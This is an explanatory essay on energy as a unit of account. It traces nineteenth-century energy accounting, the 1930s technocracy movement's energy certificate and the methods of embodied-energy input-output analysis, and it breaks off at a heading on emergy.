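# Energy as a unit of account, from the technocracy movement to AI economies

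## The idea of counting in energy and where it came from

An energy unit of account is a unit of energy, such as the kilowatt-hour, that people use in place of dollars or euros to state costs, prices or incomes. Scientists and engineers have proposed versions of it since the 1880s. The best-known version came from the technocracy movement, a group of American engineers and their followers who wanted to abolish money and give each citizen a personal entitlement to goods, counted in energy, that would expire. The movement held public attention in the United States and Canada for only a few months, in the winter of 1932-33. No country has adopted such a unit. The idea came back in 2025 and 2026, when some people who expect AI to do most of the economy's work began to argue that energy would be the measure of value in such an economy.

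### What money does

Economists usually say that money has three functions. It is a medium of exchange, which sellers accept because they can pass it on. It is a store of value, so someone who earns it this year can spend it next year. It is also a unit of account, the unit in which people state prices, debts and incomes, whether or not anyone pays with it.

The same thing normally serves as a unit of account, a medium of exchange and a store of value, but it doesn't have to. British doctors and tailors went on quoting fees in guineas (21 shillings) for more than a century after the Mint stopped striking the coin, and their customers paid in pounds. A reformer can therefore propose energy for one of these functions and not the others. The technocrats' energy certificate would have been a unit of account but hardly a medium of exchange or a store of value, because nobody could have saved it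 up or handed it to anyone else.

### Energy, power and their units

Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which something uses or delivers it. A one-kilowatt heater uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy in an hour and 24 kWh in a day. When a company announces a 100-megawatt data centre, it is stating the site's power. Running at full power for a year, the site would use 876 million kWh of energy. Prices and incomes have to be stated as amounts, so proposals for an energy currency use kilowatt-hours. But power grids often run short of power at a particular hour, and a total in kilowatt-hours doesn't show when the energy was used.

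The literature uses several units. They differ only in size, and converting between them is simple arithmetic.

| Unit | Joules | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Erg | 0.0000001 | Physicists of the 1930s, and the technocrats |
| British thermal unit (Btu) | about 1,055 | American fuel statistics |
| Kilocalorie (kcal) | about 4,190 | Nutrition, and the nineteenth-century authors below |
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 3,600,000 | Electricity bills |

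Counting in energy treats a kilowatt-hour of heat as equal to a kilowatt-hour of electricity, although the electricity is more useful to anyone who wants to run a lathe or a computer. A motor turns nearly all the electricity it receives into motion. An engine converts much less of its heat, and the second law of thermodynamics limits the fraction it can turn into work to 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the heat source and T₂ that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. With surroundings at 20°C, the limit is about 64% for steam at 550°C and 12% for a tank of water at 60°C.

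In 1881 Eduard Sacher, an obscure Austrian writer, gave figures for the energy involved in mining and using coal, which Martinez-Alier (1986) reports in *Energy-related Issues in Early Economic Literature*. A tonne of coal released 6.5 million kcal when burned. After the losses in a steam engine of the time, only about 180,000 kcal, under 3%, could replace human labour. The miner had spent about 1,136 kcal of muscular work digging the tonne out. Each figure is a defensible measure of how much energy a tonne of coal stands for, yet the largest is more than five thousand times the smallest. Anyone who wants to price coal in energy has to choose one, and physics doesn't determine which.

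### Four claims that people run together

Writers who want to "count in energy" may be making any of four claims. A person can accept one and reject the other three.

The mildest claim is that energy measures what it physically takes to produce something. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kWh of electricity whatever the metal sells for, which is useful to know. Few people dispute this, though production also takes land, water, ore and human time.

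A much stronger claim, known as the energy theory of value, is that energy explains prices. The theory can be descriptive, meaning that goods do exchange in proportion to the energy needed to make them, or normative, meaning that they should. In *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, Costanza and Herendeen (1984) define the descriptive form as the claim that economic value is proportional to a suitable energy indicator. Price data can contradict the theory when it is defined this way.

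The claim that energy should define or back money is about how monetary institutions should work. Henry Ford wanted a currency of this kind in 1921, with Thomas Edison's support, for the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. The case for such a currency doesn't depend on the energy theory of value, which holds that goods get their value from the energy used to make them. Until 1933 the United States defined the dollar as a fixed weight of gold, and nobody supposed that goods got their value from the gold used to make them.

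The fourth claim is that a society should ration incomes in units of energy, giving each person an allowance of kilowatt-hours to spend on goods. Wartime Britain did something similar with clothing coupons. Officials needed a total to divide up and the number of coupons required for each garment, but they didn't need a theory of value. The technocrats' certificate was a proposal of this kind, although its supporters often defended it with arguments for the other three claims.

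Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating each claim on this list as if it followed from the one before. The physical-cost claim is nearly indisputable, and a reader who accepts it can easily feel committed to the rest.

### The first energy accountants

Serhii Podolinsky (1850-1891), a Ukrainian physician and socialist, published what may be the first energy accounts of an economic activity between 1880 and 1883. Using French farm statistics, he calculated that a hectare of natural pasture yielded hay containing about 6.4 million kcal a year. Sown pasture yielded 7.9 million but required about 37,000 kcal of work by people and horses, so each calorie of work added 41 calories to the harvest. For wheat the gain was 22 calories. Podolinsky then asked what energy return a society needs to survive. He estimated that the human body turns about a fifth of its food into work, or perhaps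 a tenth after allowing for clothing, shelter and the people who cannot work. He concluded that human work must bring in at least ten times the energy it uses, or scarcity follows and the population may shrink.

Podolinsky counted only muscle work. He left out fertiliser and steam threshing, though he knew about both, so his ratios overstate the energy return of farms that used them. Besides setting a condition for survival, he hoped his numbers would give the labour theory of value (the doctrine that labour is the source of a good's value) a basis in physics, and he sent the work to Karl Marx. Friedrich Engels discussed it in letters to Marx in December 1882 and was unimpressed. Engels thought an energy budget might be feasible for hunting and fishing but was already hard for farming, where fertiliser had to be counted. He considered it hopeless for industry, because nobody could work out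 how much energy it took to make a needle, a screw or a hammer. Later statisticians found ways to estimate such quantities, so Engels was too pessimistic about measurement. But better statistics don't answer his other objection, that economic relations cannot be expressed in physical terms.

Sacher, who had not read Podolinsky, held that the economic task of a workforce is to win as much energy as possible from nature. He estimated the energy available per person per year at 3 million kcal for "savages" and 20.5 million for the central Europeans of his day, and he thought a nation's wealth depended mainly on this kind of energy surplus. But he could not explain prices in terms of energy. According to Martinez-Alier, Sacher wrote many obscure pages on why prices depart from energy values, and admitted that the worth of artistic work has nothing to do with the calories the artist burned. Sacher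 also thought it wrong to set wages by energy spent, because skill matters so much.

In 1884 Patrick Geddes, a Scottish biologist who later became a famous town planner, drew up a scheme that followed energy and materials through extraction, manufacture and transport, subtracting the losses at each stage. The final product was startlingly small compared with what had gone in. But Geddes noticed that Russians, Norwegians and Scots, living in roughly similar climates, consumed £7, £14 and £30 worth of goods a head each year. Bodily need could not explain the gap, so he attributed it to what he called the aesthetic element in consumption. Martinez-Alier thinks it absurd to say Geddes believed in an energy theory of value, and on this evidence that seems right.

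Mainstream economists heard about some of these ideas but did not adopt them. Hermann Laurent, a specialist in actuarial mathematics, asked Léon Walras, one of the founders of modern price theory, whether an unvarying standard of value would have to be based on physical realities. Walras rejected such a standard, answering that value depended on supply and demand, and that demand depended on what each consumer wanted.

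The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald gave the idea its slogan, an "energetic imperative" to waste no energy. He saw the whole history of culture as people gaining more energy and using it more efficiently. The sociologist Max Weber replied in 1909 that machine-woven cloth takes more energy than hand-woven cloth but is still cheaper. Weber directed his harshest irony at Ernest Solvay, a Belgian industrialist who had also written on energy and society.

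These people mostly did not build on one another's work. Ostwald cited none of his predecessors, and Frederick Soddy, who took up the subject next, cited neither Podolinsky nor Sacher. The idea seems to occur independently to people with scientific training who look at an economy and find the conservation laws missing.

### Soddy on wealth and debt

Soddy (1877-1956) won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921 for work that included the discovery of isotopes, and spent much of the rest of his career on economics. He complained that economists confuse wealth with debt. He argued that real wealth comes from the sun's energy, either as it arrives or as stored long ago in coal. People can embody that energy in wheat, houses or railways, but all of these deteriorate. Wheat rots, and a railway needs constant repair. A debt is only a claim on future wealth, and because it follows the rules of arithmetic,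 it can grow at compound interest for ever. In his lectures *Cartesian Economics*, as quoted by ERA, an Australian economic-reform group, Soddy contrasts the growth of debt, "an absurd human convention", with "the natural law of the spontaneous decrement of wealth".

If someone borrows £100 at 5% a year to buy a machine and the interest compounds, after a century the debt is 100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about £13,150. If the machine loses 5% of its value each year, by then it is worth 100 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 59 pence. No stock of machines can keep pace with such debts unless people keep adding new energy and materials.

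But the argument proves less than Soddy wanted. A borrower who pays the £5 every year out of what the machine earns, and sets something aside to replace it, owes £100 at the end of the century, not £13,150. That arrangement needs no growth. Debt becomes a problem when a whole society adds interest to principal faster than its output rises, and Soddy saw that interest must then come either from growth or from the impoverishment of debtors. Martinez-Alier adds that national accounts do subtract the wear on machines, which answers part of the complaint. But they make little or no deduction for the coal and oil used up, so the rest of the complaint still holds.

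Soddy did not believe in pricing things in energy. He called his lectures "Cartesian" because, as Resilience's *Dualist Economics* explains, he held that wealth has a physical side, subject to thermodynamics, and a useful side that depends on human purposes, and that neither can be reduced to the other. One heading in his book *The Role of Money* (1934) includes the phrase "Energy Theory of Wealth", but that theory is about where wealth comes from, not what things should cost. When others proposed replacing prices with energy certificates, he wrote that he did not understand the proposal.

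### The technocracy movement

The Americans who proposed it counted Soddy among their forerunners, but they owed at least as much to Thorstein Veblen, the economist who coined "conspicuous consumption". Veblen argued that businessmen hold back production to keep prices up and that engineers, who understood the machinery, could run industry better. He sketched a "soviet of technicians". The energy units came instead from Howard Scott, a theatrical figure in the bohemian circles of Greenwich Village, New York, who presented himself as an engineer. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, drawing on Scott's biographer, describes him as having little formal education and shaky credentials. Guido Marx, an engineering professor whom Veblen had brought to New York, met Scott at the time and "could not believe he was a trained technician".

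Scott became chief engineer of the Technical Alliance, a small research group that historians date to 1919 or 1920. Its prospectus listed the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz, the physicist Richard Tolman and Veblen, among others. A colleague of Veblen's reported that most of the men on the list had never been consulted (Adair 1970, *The Technocrats 1919-1967*). The Alliance completed some studies, including one of the lumber industry for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, and a larger one of industrial waste. In May 1921 its executive committee reported that Scott had refused to account for the money or hand over the books, and the group broke up. For the next decade Scott lectured people in Greenwich Village that production and distribution needed to be measured in energy.

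Scott gained an audience because of the Depression, which had left more than 11 million Americans out of work by the spring of 1932. He had found two allies at Columbia University: Walter Rautenstrauch, who headed the department of industrial engineering, and M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist. He and Rautenstrauch formed the Committee on Technocracy. The university provided rooms, and an architects' relief committee supplied twenty to thirty unemployed draughtsmen. They began an energy survey of North America, which was to chart a hundred years of production, employment and energy use, industry by industry. Of the 3,000 charts planned, about 150 were ready in August 1932.

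Scott had already begun announcing results, starting with a talk to the American Statistical Association in June. According to San José State University's account of the movement, one finding was that industrial employment had peaked in 1919 while output kept rising. Scott concluded that machines were destroying jobs for good and that the "price system", his name for any economy run on money, would soon collapse. A few years of falling employment followed by a slump were not enough evidence for such a sweeping forecast. But to newspaper readers in 1932, it must have looked like a long-awaited explanation, made more credible by its connection to Columbia University.

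The craze that followed was brief but enormous. One Los Angeles press sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days. But opposition soon hardened. Henry Elsner, the sociologist who wrote the fullest early history of the movement, counted the partisan articles in the *New York Times* during the five weeks from Christmas 1932 and found 18 for technocracy and 38 against (reproduced in Adair). A critic in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* pointed out that the energy unit revived an old socialist idea, the labour notes of Robert Owen's exchanges, where workers in the 1830s traded goods by the hours it took to make them.

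On 13 January 1933 Scott gave a speech at the Hotel Pierre in New York that was broadcast nationwide by radio. By all accounts it was a disaster, halting and full of unfinished sentences. Scott was predicting the end of the economic order, yet he made the damaging admission that "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power." Five days later Columbia's president disowned any academic connection with the group. On 24 January the newspapers reported that Rautenstrauch and three colleagues had broken with Scott.

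The split produced two organisations. The Continental Committee on Technocracy, which the writer Harold Loeb came to lead, wanted reform through elected government. It claimed 250,000 members, a figure Adair considers inflated. It collapsed in 1936. Scott's Technocracy Inc. expected the price system to collapse by itself and saw its job as training people to keep the machinery running afterwards.

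Hubbert stayed with Scott and supplied most of the movement's intellectual substance. He was one of the editors of Technocracy, Inc.'s *Introduction to Technocracy* (1933) and the main thinker behind the *Technocracy Study Course*, a textbook for local discussion groups that first appeared in 1934. The *Course* begins with energy and its conversions, then covers engines and the human body, which it treats as an engine about 25% efficient. It next traces energy through plants and animals to human history, which it presents as people capturing ever more energy. Economics and the energy certificate come last, so students read a good deal of sound physics and ecology before the first contestable statement about prices. Hubbert later became famous as a petroleum geologist for his 1950s prediction that American oil production would peak around 1970. Martinez-Alier regards him as a link between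 the early energy writers and the resource studies of the 1960s and 1970s.

Historians disagree about why the movement failed. One common explanation is that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal took away its audience. Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, attributes the decline to the technocrats' failure to develop a political philosophy that could reconcile rule by experts with democracy. Adair's evidence complicates any account that ends in 1933, because as nearly as he could determine, membership peaked between 1938 and 1940, years after the press had lost interest. By then Technocracy Inc. had grey uniforms, an official symbol and a salute for Scott. It had also predicted that the collapse would come in 1937, and later that it would come before 1940. The Canadian government banned the organization from 1940 to 1943 because it opposed the war. Police arrested members including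 Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor from Regina and Elon Musk's maternal grandfather. In 1947 members drove hundreds of grey cars up the Pacific coast to Vancouver to revive public interest, with little effect, and the movement split again the next year. A few sections lasted, mostly on the west coast, and Scott still led them when Adair finished his study.

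## How the technocrats' energy certificate was meant to work

The most complete design for the energy certificate is in Lesson 21 of Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course*, which describes a North America without money, elections or private industry. One organisation would run every factory, farm, railway and hospital. About a hundred directors, most of them heads of industries or public services, would form a board called the Continental Control and choose the chief executive from among themselves. The organisation would use energy certificates to distribute its output to the public.

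The authors approached distribution as production engineers. They treated consumption as the last stage of a production line. If goods pile up there, every earlier stage has to slow down and eventually stop, and they thought the Depression was a blockage of exactly this kind. So a system of distribution had to keep consumption equal to production. They wanted it to do seven things:

1. Record, day and night, how much energy the continent converts, so that planners know how much they have for construction and upkeep and how much for consumer goods.
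2. Use that record to keep production running at a steady rate, which they called a balanced load.
3. Keep a continuous inventory of everything that people produce and consume.
4. Record the type of every good and service, where it came from and where someone used it.
5. Record what each individual consumes, together with a description of the individual.
6. Leave citizens the widest possible choice in how they spend their shares.
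7. Supply every member of the population.

Most of this is bookkeeping. Only the last two items describe anything that a citizen would notice as a benefit.

### The case against money

The technocrats then checked money against their list of requirements and rejected it. They argued that a dollar doesn't measure anything physical because prices depend on scarcity. Anyone who holds money can spend it, so people can trade it, steal it, gamble it away or use it for bribes. They can also save it, and a dollar goes on circulating after its owner has spent it.

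To show the trouble that distributing money would cause, the technocrats imagined a year in which the authorities plan to produce $200 billion worth of goods and give the public exactly $200 billion to buy them. If prices rise, the money won't buy everything. Some people save part of their income, so goods stay on the shelves and factories cut back. Others lose their money to cleverer neighbours and go without. The winners eventually have enough to buy control of industry, "which brings us right back to where we started from".

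Readers in 1934 had good reason to take the complaints about prices and saving seriously. American consumer prices had fallen by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and frightened households had been hoarding cash. But the complaint about saving assumes that when one person saves, nobody else spends the money. In ordinary times, banks lend savings to firms that buy machines. This lending breaks down in a slump, and the technocrats mistook that failure for a property of money itself. John Maynard Keynes published a related diagnosis in 1936, but he proposed public spending rather than replacing money.

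In place of money the authors proposed what they called the physical cost of production, meaning the energy that a process degrades into less useful forms. A kilowatt-hour is always the same size, and the energy cost of a good can change only if the process changes. Their example was a Ford car, which covered about 15 miles on a gallon of gasoline. With worn valves and loose pistons it would need more, and in excellent condition somewhat less. For a factory, they would divide the energy it used in a given period by the number of items it made. (Finding the energy in the factory's materials and machines is harder, and Lesson 21 hardly discusses it.)

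However, a fixed unit does not give the holder fixed purchasing power. If a better kiln halves the energy needed to fire a brick, the same energy income buys twice as many bricks. Technocrats would rightly have welcomed that, but prices measured in energy would still change, in response to engineering rather than demand.

### From a continental budget to a personal income

Every two years the Continental Control would decide how much energy the continent could afford to use, taking into account its fuel resources, its existing equipment and its need for new construction. It would then subtract the energy for new plant, roads, houses, schools and hospitals, for local transport and communication, and for bringing up children. The rest would go to adults in equal shares. If E is the total budget, D the deductions and N the number of adults, each adult's income is:

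(E − D) / N

Citizens would pay nothing for schools or hospitals, because the planners would have set aside the energy for these services beforehand. According to the movement's 1938 pamphlet, Harold Fezer's *The Energy Certificate*, the energy set aside would also cover a minimum of housing space for everybody. People under 25 would receive a maintenance allowance. People would work from 25 to 45, and their income would continue until death. Women would receive the same income as men, independently of them. Income would not depend on work. Fezer left human muscle out of the accounts because it supplied less than 2% of the energy used.

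The *Study Course* defends equal incomes mainly on practical grounds. Equal incomes would simplify the records. The authors also expected the average share to be more than most people could conveniently spend, so they saw no point in giving anyone a larger one.

Nobody could transfer the income, and any unspent balance would lapse at the end of the two years. The technocrats worried that saved-up claims would upset later production, and they thought people with a guaranteed income had no need to save. They chose two years because the continent's longest production cycles, such as growing Cuban sugar cane, took somewhat more than one year, and they rounded up. The period was never quite settled. The early version that American Heritage describes lasted one year, while Fezer's certificates were valid for 14 to 15 months.

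Goods would not be wasted when a balance lapsed, because the budget was an upper limit and industry would produce only what people bought. Technocracy Inc. gave the example of a budget equal to four billion tons of coal. If the public's purchases took only three billion tons to produce, industry would leave the other billion in the ground.

Four billion tons was ambitious. Spread over two years and the continent's population of roughly 170 million, it comes to about 200,000 kcal per person per day. Americans in 1930 used about 130,000, counting all fuel burned in homes, industry and transport.

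### What the income would buy

The *Study Course* illustrated a personal income with a figure of 100,000 kcal a day, 40 times what a person eats. That is about 116 kWh a day, enough to run almost five one-kilowatt heaters around the clock, or about 84,900 kWh over two years.

A gallon of gasoline contains about 33.7 kWh. Someone who spent the whole two-year income on gasoline could buy about 2,520 gallons and, at 15 miles to the gallon, drive about 37,800 miles. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would use about 45,000 kWh over the two years, a little over half the income. The other 40,000 kWh would have to cover food beyond any free provision, clothes, furniture, holidays and everything else. In practice, driving would use up more of the income, because the charge would include the energy spent on refining the gasoline and building the car.

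These figures suggest an income that was comfortable for the time but not unlimited. Providing it would not have required a larger energy supply. A little over half of Americans in 1930 were 25 or older, so giving each of them 100,000 kcal a day would have taken roughly two-fifths of the energy the country already used.

### Making a purchase

The certificates were to be strips of watermarked paper, folded into a pocket-sized booklet. Their colour would show whether the holder was under 25, of working age or retired, and a diagonal stripe would show the holder's sex. Each certificate would also carry a registration number given at birth, the region where the holder lived and a code for their job. Fezer's specimen belonged to number 11 of the 22 blowing-engine operators in a blast-furnace department.

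The slips would have no face value. The *Study Course* compares them to bank cheques, because the amount would appear only when the holder spent one, and to traveller's cheques, because nobody else could use them. On Fezer's specimen, the holder buys a pair of men's size 11 shoes at 9:05 p.m. on the 205th day of the year. The holder signs the slip, and a machine punches it with the item, the time and the energy cost of 23 units. The machine then punches the holder's new balance, reduced from 13,090 to 13,067, on the next blank. The used slip goes to the organisation's distribution branch, which keeps everybody's accounts. The shop keeps no takings, because the same organisation runs both the shop and the factory.

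Holders could buy only things for personal use. They could not buy shares in a factory, or even a car, since they would pay for the use of vehicles by time and distance. If they ran out of blank certificates before they had spent their income, they could easily get more, because the income was a balance in a central ledger. A used certificate was a receipt, not really currency. The *Technocracy Study Course Supplement to lesson 21* (2010), a later technocrat text, defines the certificate first of all as the record of a purchase.

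The certificate would have served as a price tag, showing how much energy each item took, and as a ration coupon, limiting each person to an equal share of the budget. Headquarters would also have sorted the cancelled certificates by product, region, occupation, age and sex, and planners would have used this data to decide what to make next. The *Study Course* compares the result to the control panel of a power plant. Fezer thought purchases could even replace voting, since the public would continuously instruct the administration through them. He also noted that officials could use the records to trace a person's movements across the continent.

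A society could adopt any of these functions alone. In the technocrats' scheme, though, the data had to reveal shortages, as changing prices do in a market. If size 11 shoes sold out, their price would stay at 23 units, because making them would still take the same energy. Headquarters would see the shortage in the data and order more.

That works as long as there is spare leather, machinery and staff, but not for a house by the sea or a seat in the front row, because planners cannot order more of them. Equal incomes and fixed energy prices leave no way to decide who gets such things. The 2010 supplement partly acknowledges the problem, noting that income now limits who buys what and that a technocracy would have to cope without that limit. It proposes a "consumer profile" for each citizen. In its examples, a hunter would qualify for a gun and ammunition and a gardener for a home with garden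 space, so officials would have to decide who counted as either.

### The dispute over abundance

The technocrats knew that their scheme depended on abundance. Fezer wrote that the certificate was "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions". His example of abundance was air, which nobody trades because there is always enough, and he believed that other necessities could become just as plentiful.

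But an energy allowance would serve no purpose if shoes and travel were as plentiful as air, and by Fezer's own account the certificate would not work if they were scarce. The best reply is that the technocrats had something in between in mind, an allowance that few people would ever use up, like a generous data limit on a phone plan. This is coherent, but it requires an economy that can produce more than most people want to consume, which the technocrats thought North America already had.

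Part of their evidence was idle equipment. The *Study Course* measures this by the load factor, a machine's output divided by what it would produce if it always ran at full power. Power stations usually ran at around 30%, and seldom above 40%. The busiest long-distance telephone lines carried conversations for 4 hours in 24. The average car was in use for about an hour a day. The technocrats inferred that the same equipment could produce much more, or that much less equipment could produce the same output. They also blamed shoddy goods, and thought razor blades designed to save energy might last three years instead of three days.

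Much of this spare capacity was less useful than it looked. People want electricity and telephone calls at the same hours as their neighbours, so a power company needs enough generators for a winter evening, and running them at full power at four in the morning would produce electricity that nobody needed. The argument is stronger for cars, because a shared fleet could carry the same passengers with fewer vehicles, though it would still have to be large enough for rush hour.

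The *Study Course* also argues that consumption has a natural limit, because a person has only 24 hours in a day, sleeps for a third of them and spends much of the rest on things that use few goods. But a limit on hours doesn't limit how much energy someone can use in an hour. By the *Study Course*'s own figures, a day's income of 100,000 kcal would buy enough gasoline to drive about 52 miles, which a motorist could use up in little more than an hour.

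Popular versions of the claim were much bolder. Harold Loeb of the rival Continental Committee suggested that nobody would have to work more than about four hours a day, four days a week. The cover of The Technocrats Magazine (1933) offered a choice between 30 million unemployed and $20,000 a year for every family, payable in "energy dollars". In 1929, the best year before the slump, the United States produced about $104 billion in goods and services, or roughly $3,500 for each of its 30 million households. Paying every household $20,000 would have taken nearly six times that output. In 1934 the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, estimated that full use of the country's plant and workers could have raised 1929 output by about a fifth.

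Many contemporaries accepted the technocrats' premise about machines but doubted their conclusions. Time reported that Columbia's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, had at first praised their data "without accepting their inferences". The reviewer in VQR agreed that mechanical proficiency had made some basic economic institutions obsolete. Edgar Hardcastle, a British socialist with no attachment to the price system, conceded in 1933 that output per hour had risen but accused Scott's group of "hopelessly exaggerating the extent of the increase". Such figures are easy to inflate. One worker at a new machine may replace fifty, but other people have to build and maintain the machine and supply its materials.

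Economists had been arguing about machines and jobs for more than a century. In *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress* (1933), Dankert quoted the French economist J. B. Say's remark that new machines "produce more alarm than injury", and thought a poll that year would find opinion widely divided. In *The Problem of Unemployment* (1931), Paul Douglas and Aaron Director argued that displaced workers would eventually find other jobs, because cheaper goods leave buyers with money to spend on something else. Director also published a pamphlet on the economics of technocracy in 1933.

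The argument that displaced workers find new jobs assumes that people will want more goods when they can afford them, and the real disagreement was over that assumption. If wants are nearly satisfied, better machines produce unemployment and unsold goods, and a system for sharing out work and income makes sense. If wants keep growing, scarcity continues, and a society still needs some way to decide what to make and who gets it.

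The Continental Committee, a technocrat group, admitted to "fantastic figures" and "pseudo-scientific jargon" in an August 1934 bulletin quoted in IEET's *1930s Post-Scarcity Dreams*. It still maintained that material scarcity would end as soon as people willed it.

The technocrats correctly saw that North America could produce far more than it did in 1933, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, but they wrongly expected that people would soon have all they wanted. Energy use per head in the United States did level off, but not until the 1970s, at around 250,000 kcal a day, and it has since fallen to about 190,000. Over the same half-century, Americans more than doubled their spending per head, after inflation.

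## How the energy content of a good is measured

The *Study Course* suggested dividing a factory's energy use by its output. Energy analysts call the result direct energy. For the shoes on Fezer's specimen certificate, this figure would leave out the energy used elsewhere to make the leather, the glue and the sewing machines.

An imaginary economy with two industries shows how to count the energy used to make a good's inputs. In a year, a steel mill burns 4,800 megawatt-hours (MWh, or thousands of kWh) of fuel, wears out 10 trucks and makes 1,000 tonnes of steel. A truck factory burns 1,000 MWh of fuel, uses 200 tonnes of steel and makes 100 trucks. The direct energy is therefore 4.8 MWh for a tonne of steel and 10 MWh for a truck. But each truck contains two tonnes of steel, which adds 9.6 MWh. Making that steel wore out a fiftieth of a truck, which adds another 0.2 MWh, plus the energy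 for the steel in that fraction of a truck, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the total for a truck converges to 20 MWh.

Algebra gives the same answer without the endless chain. Call the embodied energy of a tonne of steel s and that of a truck t. For each industry, the energy going in must equal the energy embodied in what comes out:

4,800 + 10t = 1,000s

1,000 + 200s = 100t

The truck equation gives t = 10 + 2s. Substituting this into the steel equation gives 4,900 = 980s, so s is 5 MWh and t is 20 MWh, twice the fuel that the truck works itself burns per truck. After replacing what it used up, the economy has 800 tonnes of steel and 90 trucks left over. These embody 4,000 + 1,800 = 5,800 MWh, which equals the fuel that the two industries burned.

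For a real economy, analysts write the same balance as E + eU = eV′. E lists the direct energy each industry takes in, U is a table of what each industry uses, V′ is a table of what each one makes, and e lists the unknown embodied energies. If there are as many industries as products, a computer can easily find the solution, e = E(V′ − U)⁻¹. Costanza and Herendeen solved it for the American economy of 1963, 1967 and 1972, divided into 87 sectors. They assumed, as other input-output studies do, that doubling an industry's output doubles all its inputs.

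Statisticians rarely know the physical quantities one industry buys from another, but they know how much it spends. The input-output tables are therefore in dollars, and the results are energy intensities in Btu per dollar. For footwear in 1967 the intensity was about 92,000 Btu per dollar, in 1972 prices, so a $20 pair of shoes embodied about 540 kWh. By the same method a $40 pair embodied twice as much, even if it was made with the same leather and machines and cost more only because of its brand. An energy figure calculated this way is partly a money price in another unit. A society without money would have to count its inputs in physical units, which is a good reason for the technocrats' continuous inventory of everything.

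### Workers, sunlight and government

Perfect records would still leave the accountant with decisions to make. The example above treats labour as free, but steelworkers heat their homes and drive to work. Suppose the mill has 90 workers and the truck works has 80, and that their households burn 1,100 MWh of fuel a year and buy 20 trucks. Households then become a third industry, which produces labour. If w is the energy embodied in one worker's labour for a year, the equations are:

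1,100 + 20t = 170w

4,800 + 10t + 90w = 1,000s

1,000 + 200s + 80w = 100t

The solution is 10 MWh for a worker, 6 MWh for a tonne of steel and 30 MWh for a truck. The truck's stated energy content has risen by half, although nothing in either factory has changed.

Costanza and Herendeen included both households and government, treating taxes as payment for government services. They argued that leaving these sectors out ignores the energy used to provide services that every industry needs. Including them raised the correlation (R²) between embodied energy and dollar output in 1967 from 0.39 to 0.87. Costanza and Herendeen conceded that the right choice depends on the purpose of the analysis.

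For an energy income like the technocrats', the energy content of goods has to exclude what workers consume. The example economy, households included, uses 6,900 MWh. If labour is counted as carrying no energy, the tags on everything left for households and investment, including household fuel, add up to 6,900 MWh, so planners could divide that total among citizens. If labour is counted as carrying energy, the tags on the same goods add up to 8,600 MWh, because a steelworker's heating, for example, is counted once when the steelworker buys fuel and again in the price of steel. In an economy where AI and robots did all the work, this dispute would mostly disappear, because few people would deny that a robot's electricity is an input to production.

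The energy content of a good also depends on whether sunlight counts as an input. A hectare of France receives roughly 10 billion kcal of sunlight a year, which Podolinsky's natural pasture turned into hay containing 6.4 million kcal. The hay embodies about 1,600 times the energy it contains if sunlight counts, and almost none if it doesn't. Costanza and Herendeen counted only fossil, hydroelectric and nuclear energy. The usual argument for leaving sunlight out is that the sun would have shone on the field anyway. That is reasonable, but the field could have grown something else, and an account that leaves out both sunlight and land won't include the crop given up.

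The choice of which energy to count matters for an economy that runs on solar power. A typical panel needs about 5 kWh of sunlight to deliver 1 kWh of electricity, and making the panel took less than 0.1 kWh for each kWh it will deliver over its lifetime. An accountant could defend 5 kWh, 1 kWh or less than 0.1 kWh as the energy content of the same kWh of electricity.

### Joint products, machines and electricity

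Many processes make several products at once. A sheep gives wool and meat, and a refinery makes petrol, diesel and tar. A refinery with ten products gives only one equation for their ten unknown energy contents. Hannon, Costanza and Herendeen (1986), in *Measures of Energy Cost and Value in Ecosystems*, call the division of inputs among joint products an unresolved problem in economics and describe two standard ways around it.

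Suppose a plant burns 100 kWh of gas to deliver 35 kWh of electricity and 45 kWh of heat for nearby homes. An accountant can divide the gas between the two products by their shares of total output, but adding up the output requires a common unit, normally dollars. If electricity sells for three times as much per kWh as heat, its share is 70% of the gas, or 2 kWh of gas per kWh of electricity. Dividing the gas by energy content instead would give 1.25 kWh of gas per kWh of electricity.

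Alternatively, the accountant can look up how much gas other producers use to make the same heat. If ordinary boilers would have needed 50 kWh of gas, the other 50 kWh is assigned to the electricity, or about 1.4 kWh of gas per kWh of electricity. This method sometimes gives absurd results. If most homes had old stoves that needed 110 kWh of gas for the same heat, the plant's electricity would have a negative energy content.

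Hannon and colleagues proved that the two standard methods agree if analysts weight each product by its own embodied energy. But the calculation then needs as many processes as products, and a refinery doesn't provide them. Splitting by price always works, but it depends on the money prices that an energy unit is supposed to replace. (Negative figures can also come from bad data. Costanza and Herendeen at first got them for three sectors, including radio and television broadcasting, which the official tables showed consuming its entire output. They merged it with communications.)

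Machines that last for years are another difficulty. One that took 1,000 MWh to build adds 100 MWh a year to the energy content of its products if it lasts ten years, and 50 MWh if it lasts twenty. The owner has to guess the machine's lifespan when the first product goes on sale. Many input-output tables avoid the guess by treating new machines as final products, but this leaves the energy used to build them out of the total for the goods they help to make. Hannon and colleagues would count the energy it takes today to replace the worn-out equipment. They were responding to work by the economists Piero Sraffa and Paul Samuelson, who had shown that costs match prices only if the charge for old equipment includes interest for the years since it was built.

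Finally, the accountant has to decide how to count electricity relative to heat. According to the figures Costanza and Herendeen used, delivering 1 Btu of electricity to an American customer in 1972 took about 3.8 Btu of primary energy, mostly fuel burned in power stations. For refined oil products, the figure was 1.15 Btu. At the electricity ratio, the 14,000 kWh of electricity used to make a tonne of aluminium counts as about 53,000 kWh of primary energy. The ratio depends on the power stations, so aluminium's measured energy content would fall if the grid became more efficient, even if the smelter changed nothing.

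A good's measured energy content also depends on where the energy enters the accounts. Coal mining in 1967 had an intensity of 3.4 million Btu per dollar if accountants record coal's energy at the mine, but only about 65,000 if they record it where the coal is burned.

### Emergy

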